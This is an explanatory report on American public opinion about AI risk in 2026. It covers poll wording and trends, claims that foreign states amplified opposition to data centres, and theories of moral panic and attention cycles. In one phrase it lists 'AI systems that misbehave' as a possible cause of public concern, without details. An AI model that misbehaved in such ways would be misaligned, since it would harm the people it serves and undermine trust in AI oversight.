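# How media cycles, elite cues and foreign influence shape public perception of AI risk

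## What the public thinks about AI risk and how it is measured

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field believe and feel about the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI). These harms range from higher electricity bills near new data centres to job losses and human extinction. American pollsters have asked about them regularly since about 2021. By the autumn of 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, AI had become an issue in major political races. That October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting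 workers.

People disagree about what produced this worry and whether it is justified. These are separate questions, because both propaganda and honest experts can lead people to true or false beliefs. It helps to know first exactly what people worry about, how many of them do, and since when.

### Kinds of AI risk

Broadly, AI risk is any possible harm from AI. The most local kind concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling, and neighbours fear higher bills, noise and pollution. People may also fear for their own job or for the number of jobs in the country. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as breaking into computer systems or faking a video of a politician. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Most poll questions on it mention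 only the killing, so they give little idea of what people think about a future in which humans survive but no longer decide anything.

The level of public concern varies widely by risk. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026, and found that 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (faked video and audio), 54% about the erosion of privacy, 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 44% about harmful weapons. Only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. Counting those who were "somewhat" concerned, 76% worried about AI replacing human jobs, while 36% of employed people worried about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut.

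Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, also made people choose between misuse and loss of control: 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rate a random 15 of 71 short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts saw less risk overall, but the two groups judged the criminal use of AI similarly and disagreed sharply about AI deciding legal cases.

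A poll that finds high concern about one kind of AI risk is poor evidence of concern about another. Many people in a town that votes down a data centre may never have thought about AI causing human extinction, and someone who fears extinction may be happy to live next to a data centre.

### Concern and salience

Pollsters measure public concern by asking people how worried they are. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. The two can differ greatly, because a question about AI makes people think about it when they may not have done so for weeks.

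The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, about the likelihood of human extinction from AI and the issues that mattered most to them. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who said it was likely.

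One reading of that result is that respondents don't care. But some may have picked "likely" without firmly believing it, and others may believe it but think nothing can be done. A truck driver in rural Minnesota, who feared mainly for his job, mentioned the film *The Terminator* to the Los Angeles Times and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The poll took place before a widely reported resignation in September 2026 made AI a more prominent public issue, and such a rise in salience can happen with hardly any change in what people believe.

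Comparing AI with other dangers has a similar effect. When YouGov asked about AI and other possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, at least four of the others worried more people than AI did. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three most likely causes, and nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change with 34%.

### How wording changes the answer

Two polls of Americans in overlapping weeks of early 2026 found levels of opposition to local data centres that differed by 22 points. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between March 2 and 18 and asked whether they favoured or opposed a data centre in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." Gallup offered two degrees of favour and two of opposition, with no middle option, and found 71% opposed and 27% in favour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University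 of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults, mostly online, between February 17 and March 20 about "the construction of new data centers in your area" and offered "neither" as a middle answer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 49% were opposed, 21% were supportive and 30% chose "neither".

The middle answer probably explains much of the gap, since Gallup's respondents had to take a side or decline to answer. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because strong opposition also differed, at 48% for Gallup and 31% for Annenberg, and people with strong feelings do not usually choose "neither". Gallup's question mentioned AI, whereas Annenberg's did not, although it appeared among other questions about AI. Earlier in the same interview, Gallup had also asked how much people worried about the environmental impact of AI data centres, which may have given respondents a reason to oppose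 them. Some people also answer differently when speaking to an interviewer than when responding on a screen. Both results are sound for the question asked, but the difference between them is not evidence of a trend.

Extinction questions vary even more. Three polls from the autumn of 2026 could each support a different headline:

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | How concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
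| Politico and Public First, September 13–15 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate, significant or almost certain |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Whether the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 33% said high risk |

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% of the 2,064 American adults in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the October figure and also reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

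Much of the gap between 73% and 33% comes from the word "concerned". Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-hundred chance may well be very concerned because the stakes are so high, but would not call the risk high. A question about concern therefore measures both how likely people think the outcome is and how bad it would be, and the two cannot be separated afterwards. "Potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "extinction".

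Some answers also seem inconsistent. Android Central (2025) reported an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which most respondents thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, since a less intelligent AI could still be destructive if it controlled missiles, but the likelier explanation is that many respondents agree with any plausible statement they are offered. In early 2026, YouGov also asked its extinction question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned when the same question was about AI. The AI question may partly measure unease about technology in general, or people may now think of AI when they hear the word "technology".

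### The poll record from 2022 to 2026

Only repeated questions with the same wording can show change, and Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The best general series comes from the non-partisan pollster Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when 3,488 adults took part. The big rise in general concern thus came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the level has changed little since.

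The overall trend is flat, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

Expectations about the labour market did worsen, but workers' fear for their own jobs hardly changed. The share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows a steeper rise in the share expecting fewer job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov (2025) reports that 35% of workers feared for their own jobs in both July 2023 and June 2025, and the figure was 36% in the April 2026 survey.

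#### Data centres

The clearest rise in 2026 was in opposition to data centres. Annenberg repeated its question with 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19 and published the results in August. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area had risen from 49% to 61%, and support had fallen from 21% to 14%. Among the 1,241 respondents who had also answered in the spring, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so differences in who was sampled cannot explain the change.

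General opinion of AI held steady. In the spring, 42% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of people who never used AI expected a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The two groups differed little on local data centres, which 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed.

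People who oppose AI data centres in their area mostly give practical reasons. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, respondents explained their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Gallup also asked about nuclear power stations in the same terms, and 53% opposed one in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data centre.

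Seb Wride, head of research at the London polling firm Public First, has a different explanation for the opposition. In an August 2026 survey of 2,007 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, many people preferred leaving land undeveloped to having a data centre on it. Wride told ITIF (2026) that the hostility reflects "growing concern about AI in general" and that developers have ended up at the front of an argument about how fast AI should advance. In the Annenberg panel, however, opposition grew between spring and summer while general concern about AI did not, which is evidence against his explanation for that period. Existing concern may still have contributed, if people who already disliked AI saw the local data centre as something they could vote on.

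#### Extinction risk

The longest comparable series of polls on extinction risk begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asked 20,810 adults a single question about whether AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reported the result from late 2024.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
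|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern dipped in 2024 and then recovered. The latest sample has a margin of error of almost four points, so the level of concern in spring 2026 is indistinguishable from that in spring 2023. Readers of an accurate article about the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June could easily have mistaken a recovery for a new high.

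Concern about AI did rise later in 2026, but mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern among liberals had grown from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Yet the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, little changed from March. Public concern therefore rose sharply in 2026 about data centres and among some groups, such as liberals and the young, but not among everyone or about every kind of AI risk.

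### Other countries

How much Americans differ from people in other countries depends on which risk the pollster asks about. On AI in general, they are among the more worried. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. On data centres, Americans are nearly alone. The slides in Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) describe strong opposition as a "uniquely American phenomenon" for now.

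Views on extinction risk are much more alike across countries. The Politico and Public First poll of September 13–15, 2026 surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average, 12% thought this almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States. Between 45% and 51% in each country wanted to pause development of more powerful systems. American politics or electricity prices might explain the data-centre figures, but they would not easily explain these.

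### Terms and explanations

In the study of media and politics, agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. A subject that fills the news for weeks comes to seem pressing, whatever people think of it, but the coverage affects their opinions only indirectly. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, executive, expert or religious leader that people use as a shortcut in forming an opinion. In 2026 the cues on AI conflicted. President Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development.

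An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion, and it is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. Amplification means spreading a message that already exists. If a foreign government's fake accounts repost an Ohio family's complaint about its electricity bill, they amplify a complaint that the family made on its own about a real bill.

There are four competing explanations for the rise in concern about AI. The first is that foreign states, above all China and Russia, have stoked fear of AI to slow down a rival. The second is that news coverage feeds a panic, with each alarming story making the next more believable. The third is that advocacy groups and their funders have run organised campaigns to turn the public against AI or its unchecked development. The fourth is that people are responding to real events, such as rising bills, lost jobs and AI systems that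 misbehave, and to sincere warnings from AI experts.

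## The case that foreign states are stoking fear of AI

People who blame foreign states for the backlash against AI start by asking who would gain from it. The United States and China are competing to build the most advanced AI. American companies need large data centres to do so, and each usually needs approval from a town or county. If enough residents object, construction slows. A rival government could therefore gain an advantage just by encouraging objections that Americans already have.

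The fullest statement of this view is Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published in May 2026 by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. Lyman notes that towns and counties had already passed at least 54 moratoriums on data centres, and that Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month freeze on large ones before the governor vetoed it. He also points out that Chinese state media warn American readers that data centres push up electricity bills, while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of AI data centres in China. This asymmetry, he writes, "is what gives the operation away". The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, and Lyman was once public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company.

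Republicans in Congress took up the argument in three letters. On June 4, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to the director of the FBI and the co-chairs of President Trump's science advisory council. They wanted a briefing by June 18, according to Gizmodo. They saw "strong evidence" that local opposition to data centers was due at least in part to campaigns with links to China (Portuondo 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). On June 10, Cotton (2026), the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". On July 21, Gooden (2026) and five House colleagues asked the department whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents.

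All three letters draw on Lyman's work, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The House letter also cites a report by the advocacy group Power the Future, as The Washington Times (2026) noted. Power the Future says the report exposes national environmental organisations, billionaire donors and professional activists, who are mostly domestic actors. Gooden also cites OpenAI's findings, which came out in June. Cotton cites only Lyman and a 2023 investigation by the New York Times. Both of Cotton's sources were public, but The Washington Times wrote that he had "disclosed" a Chinese campaign, which may have led readers to assume that the committee's chairman was drawing on secret intelligence.

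The weaker form of this view is that foreign states amplify existing public opposition, and the stronger form is that they create it. Lyman and Cotton both write that Americans have legitimate worries about energy costs and natural resources, and they accuse foreign states of exploiting them. TechNet, a technology trade group, went further when it welcomed the House letter, referring to foreign actors behind coordinated efforts "to generate public opposition". The opposition should fade once the foreign accounts are gone if foreign states created it, but it will carry on much as before if they only amplified it.

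### Covert accounts run from China

The best-documented covert operation came to light because its operators used an American chatbot. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on June 10, describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, used VPNs to hide their location. They started from real news stories, several of them about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short English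 comments arguing that data centres raise demand, that higher demand raises the auction price, and that ordinary households end up paying. They also had it caption stock pictures of the electricity market. Fake accounts then posted the results on X, with hashtags such as "capacityauction" and links to genuine news articles.

The same people uploaded their work reports to ChatGPT for polishing, which gave OpenAI an unusually direct view of their aims. They wanted believable accounts that would last, and they had studied how platforms detect coordination. One report described plans for a parallel effort on Facebook, with everyday personas, paid advertisements and backup accounts. The team also aimed content at Chinese people living abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults against the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and ChatGPT refused to write the inflammatory ones. Few commercial clients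 would pay for abuse of a dissident, so these requests support OpenAI's judgement that the team was serving a government.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments that attacked American tariffs and accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. The operators asked for cartoons showing President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The vocabulary in the prompts suggested that the operators were connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. The fake X accounts that posted this material also appeared to belong to a wider network whose members falsely claimed that a breach of ChatGPT had exposed their data. OpenAI linked the two groups because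 they reposted each other and, on one occasion, accounts from both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

On August 27, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*, the accounts had names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson and shared stories from outlets including The Southern Maryland Chronicle. Two hundred accounts are far too little evidence for the headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026).

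X's discovery was probably not new either. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that X's sample posts used the same illustrations OpenAI had published in June. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for the "capacityauction" hashtag and found 90 posts, all from January. He considered the two disclosures "very, very clearly connected". Anyone who read the announcements as they came out could easily have counted the same Chinese campaign against data centres twice.

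Much of what these accounts posted was also true, or at least arguable. Several linked to local coverage of an auction by PJM, a large grid operator. The auction had in fact ended at the highest price the rules allowed. X objected that the people making the claims were not who they appeared to be, but it did not call any of the claims false.

### State media and content farms

Other foreign material is much easier to attribute, because the publishers are openly state-run. Lyman lists several examples. In October 2025, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for a jump in American energy prices, and in March 2026 China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". The Russian broadcaster RT promoted campaigns to ban data centres in Maine, New York, South Carolina and Oklahoma.

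Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) tried to measure this coverage. Alethea sells protection against such campaigns, so it benefits commercially if they look serious. It counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day. The count may include some neutral reporting, because Alethea introduces the 700 as part of a push against data centres but elsewhere on the same page calls them simply mentions of data centres. Four a day across three countries' state media is also not many, given that data centres were in the American news all year.

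The purpose of the coverage is harder to establish. About 46 of the Chinese articles presented China's computing infrastructure as a success and America's as a failure, and Chinese outlets repeated that story to readers at home. Such an article could be meant to stop a data centre in Virginia or merely to make China look good. Iranian outlets tied data centres to pollution and to companies with supposed links to Israel, which fits what they publish about America in general. State media in rival countries report American troubles of every kind. To show a campaign against AI in particular, researchers would have to compare this coverage with coverage of, say, American housing or health care, and Alethea did not publish such a comparison.

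Alethea also describes covert fabrication, separate from the state media coverage. Its main example is Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for imitating news sites, which published two fake stories about the Firebird data centre in Hrazdan, Armenia. Storm-1516 used a fake TechCrunch page to predict a magnitude 7.4 earthquake near the data centre within 35 days, and a fake Gizmodo page, under a real journalist's name, to claim that the site's power supply could not support the data centre. Alethea gives no example of Storm-1516 inventing a story about an American data centre. Its closest example is Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which described the data-centre build-out as a burden on ordinary Americans.

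The third layer is mass-produced AI content. People in Bangladesh ran Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana" and shared AI-generated pictures attacking data centres there. TikTok accounts published near-identical "breaking news" videos with machine narration. Alethea offers no evidence that a government was behind either. The dramatic thumbnails, clickbait headlines and constant posting are typical of people who earn money from views. Such people choose subjects that already draw attention, so if money was the motive here, this content is a result of American concern at least as much as a cause of it. Alethea also includes in this layer a comic strip that Chinese operators made with ChatGPT, which is part of OpenAI's first cluster, discussed earlier.

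### How far the attribution goes

To attribute an operation fully, an investigator has to show that the accounts are fake, that people in a certain country run them, who those people are, whether a government gave them the task, and what it hoped to achieve. Evidence for one step can be strong while the next is a guess. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* draws on DiResta's experience of this work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024. Platforms can see login patterns and device data that may show where a network operates, but these do not always reveal who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it.

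By that standard, OpenAI's evidence on the first cluster is good for the early steps. OpenAI identified a type of company and a type of client, and drew on the operators' own reports. But it did not show that a provincial government, let alone leaders in Beijing, had asked for posts about data centres in particular. A contractor who has to keep hundreds of American personas posting might pick electricity bills because people were already angry about them. X disclosed much less. It called the accounts "suspected" Chinese ones, and did not say who ran them or what the other 199,800 were doing. DiResta asks whether the 200 formed a dedicated campaign or were one theme in a much larger spam operation.

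Nearly everyone who published these findings has a stake in data centres. OpenAI depends on them, and so do the AI companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest". This is a reason to be cautious about the reports' emphasis and headlines, but it gives little reason to doubt that the accounts existed, since Linvill found some of them independently. OpenAI also reported no meaningful breakout, a finding that a company would be unlikely to invent to discredit its critics.

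The best reply from those who blame foreign states is that the known operations may be a small part of the whole. OpenAI can see only the operators who use its models. In February it reported that China's plans for such work emphasised Chinese models running on local machines, which American companies cannot monitor. Platforms also share less information with researchers and with one another than they once did. DiResta's former colleagues found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already identified as part of such networks, including 81 with links to China. Undetected operations are therefore likely, but it is not known what they are about or whether they are more skilful than the ones that were caught.

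### The funding claims

Lyman's other evidence concerns money, and his most serious claim is about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and once consulted for the Chinese technology company Huawei. Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News Digital review that Lyman cites. The groups he funds include Tricontinental, a think tank, and the People's Forum, a nonprofit in New York. His network has also supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war organisation that his wife co-founded. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the network's output closely followed Chinese government positions and that its members worked together.

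The groups clearly share Beijing's outlook on many subjects, and their main funder lives in China. These are grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that Beijing chooses what the groups publish. The People's Forum has called Singham "a Marxist comrade" who gave away most of his wealth, and someone with those convictions would not need instructions to pay for attacks on American technology companies. Cotton writes that investigations have found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". That phrase appears in Lyman's report and comes from a charge sheet that the Delhi Police filed in a case against NewsClick, an Indian outlet in the same network. A charge sheet is a police accusation, but Lyman's conclusion describes its contents as "judicially identified", as though a court had ruled on them.

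American investigators may settle the question. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal to register, so a case under it would depend on whether there was such a request or direction. CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* reported in July that Singham was being investigated under foreign-agent and tax law. No charges are publicly known. Prosecutors can obtain private messages and bank records, which would be much better evidence than a comparison of articles.

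Most of the network's articles that Lyman cites attack American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Tricontinental was making that argument in 2021, before the relevant controls existed. A reader persuaded by it would want fewer limits on Chinese AI but would have no new reason to fear AI. CodePink did publish an article against data centres in January 2026, naming two of Meta's sites. Peoples Dispatch, a news site in the network, attacked the use of AI in the war on Iran. Lyman notes that Tricontinental published a piece on the same day and calls this "often the signature" of coordinated messaging. The two outlets share a funder and may well coordinate, but Tricontinental's piece was about Chinese progress in technology, so the two pieces did not make the same point.

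#### The Wyss and Oak foundations

The largest sums have no connection to China's government. Lyman reports that six charitable bodies with foreign ties have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. He writes most about the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's two organisations, which have given about $700 million, and the Oak Foundation, established by the British businessman Alan Parker. Oak gave over $750 million to more than 150 American groups in the decade to 2024.

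Lyman writes that "a significant portion" of the $2 billion now goes to the organisations driving the campaign against data centres, and Cotton repeats this. The only total Lyman gives for such organisations comes from the American Energy Institute, which found that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2% of $2 billion, and it covers everything the groups do. Unless they work only on data centres, the amount that paid for that work must be smaller still. The two figures come from different reports and may not count the same donors, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

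The links to particular campaigns are also indirect. In December 2025, more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. One signatory was Americans for Financial Reform, whose charitable arm had received $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation in 2024. Four others, including 350.org and Oil Change International, receive money from Oak. A grant shows that a donor wanted an organisation's work to continue. Showing that the donor also directed the organisation's position on data centres would require conditions attached to the grant, instructions, or a change of position after the money arrived, and Lyman offers none of these. Environmental groups that have spent years fighting fossil fuels could be expected, whoever funds them, to object to data centres because they use enormous amounts of electricity.

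Lyman does report one connection between Oak and China. The foundation has paid environmental groups, one of them based in Beijing, to reduce emissions from China's Belt and Road programme of overseas construction. This shows that Oak works with Chinese bodies on climate, but it does not suggest that they have any say over its American grants. The money is not secret either. Lyman writes that "None of this is hidden", and he found the Wyss grant in a list that the foundation publishes. Americans may reasonably object to foreign donors paying for domestic advocacy, even openly, but that objection does not depend on a link to China.

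Chinese state media reason the same way about American critics of China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented a Wired report as proof that Americans hype a "China AI threat". The report was about Build American AI, a group linked to a super PAC that technology investors fund. The group may well have paid people to stoke fear of China, but that would not mean that everyone who worries about Chinese AI is repeating a paid message, and the same caution applies to opponents of data centres.

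#### The two Chinese panellists

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI". Two of the four speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University who advises China's State Council and chairs a national committee on AI governance. Lyman shows that Chinese state media have published or interviewed both men many times, and he calls the panel the "culmination" of an influence campaign.

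Xue's government role is a good reason to treat his remarks with caution, as with those of any foreign official. But both men spoke under their own names at a public event, so this was not a covert operation. Sanders had introduced his bill for a moratorium on data centres a month earlier, so they cannot have talked him into it there. Lyman also writes that they were invited to advise the United States on slowing its build-out, but in the remarks he quotes, Xue instead called the idea of an AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety. Lyman accepts that the two governments may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, which would mean Americans talking to people much like Xue.

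### Earlier operations

Chinese operators have run online campaigns against foreign industrial projects before. In 2022, a network that researchers call Spamouflage or Dragonbridge used fake accounts to denigrate Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company that planned a processing plant in Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dominates the market. After announcements of new production in North America, the network also targeted Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth. OpenAI reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both concluded that the network aimed to damage China's competitors.

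The case makes the motive behind the data-centre posts more credible because it involves the same country, the same methods and a similar industrial rivalry. It most closely resembles the false stories about ChatGPT's user data, which also targeted a named company. OpenAI also cites China's five-year plans as a parallel, since they prioritised rare earths in 2021 and AI in 2025, each time before the attacks. That is weaker evidence because such plans prioritise many industries.

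The other useful precedent concerns elections. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks of fake accounts that had targeted that year's midterms. Its staff had linked three to China and three to Iran. DiResta's group helped analyse the roughly 706,000 tweets, most of which received no likes. The accounts had joined political arguments that real Americans were already having, as Russian trolls had done earlier with Black Lives Matter. On Reddit, a few Iranian accounts endorsed left-wing candidates for lesser offices. In these cases, foreign states joined American quarrels that they had not started, so it would be surprising if they had left data centres alone.

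### Which AI risks the operations addressed

The documented operations focused almost entirely on local and economic harm. The first ChatGPT cluster and X's 200 accounts dealt with electricity prices and grid strain. State media added water use, pollution and household costs. The second cluster attacked tariffs and American dominance in technology, which are hardly AI risks, and the accounts around it spread a false story about privacy. Some Iranian coverage also presented data centres as part of a military build-up.

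OpenAI, X and Alethea describe no operation that promoted extinction risk, and nobody else appears to have published an account of one. The closest case in Lyman's report is the Sanders panel, an open event that an American senator organised. The known operations therefore do little to explain the fear of extinction that pollsters found in both Europe and America.

China's public statements do not suggest such a campaign either. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. A government that wanted Americans to slow down out of fear might have welcomed the call for a slowdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the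 essay a "Cold War playbook". They were reacting mainly to the chip restrictions, so their response is weak evidence of Beijing's view of extinction risk. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a more informative essay that same weekend. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that Chen worried most about social instability from deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberattacks, and did not mention human extinction.

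Governments can say one thing openly and another through fake accounts, and some research methods would miss this. Two Six Technologies, for example, studies fake and automated accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Chinese or pro-Russian material. It excludes deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics, so it would not count a fake American account that posted only about the end of the world.

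## The case that fear of AI is a moral panic

If foreign accounts did not create the fear of AI, Americans may have worked themselves into it. Sceptics who take this view call the alarm of 2026 a moral panic and compare it with the Salem witch trials or the scare over comic books. Sociologists have used the term since the early 1970s, and they use it more precisely than most columnists do.

### What sociologists mean by a moral panic

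Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to disturbances involving two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts. In his account, a person, group or condition comes to seem a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in stereotypes, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" take a stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The threat then disappears or drops out of sight, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen called the people blamed folk devils.

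Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into a checklist in 1994. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises their five criteria:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses.
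- Volatility: the alarm rises suddenly and can fade just as fast.

Garland thinks the list leaves out two features of moral panics that mattered to Cohen. People condemn as well as fear, and they treat the threat as a symptom of something wider. His example is the reaction to a series of fatal shootings in London in early 2007. An opposition politician said Britain needed to be "recivilized" and complained about obesity, burglary and Britons' poor foreign-language skills. Police figures showed murders and gun crime falling at the time, although Garland adds in a note that murders had risen over the previous two decades.

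### Cycles of attention and of technology

In the same year as Cohen, Anthony Downs made the related argument that American attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" (*Up and down with ecology*, 1972). At first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can fix the problem quickly. Gradually, people realise what a solution would cost them and who benefits from the way things are. They become discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about the problem, and a newer issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than at the start, and the agencies set up during the alarm keep working.

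Downs's theory is about how much attention the public pays to a problem. His examples included racism, poverty and pollution, which he considered real, and he thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed. So if interest in AI fades in 2027, that will not show that the danger was imaginary.

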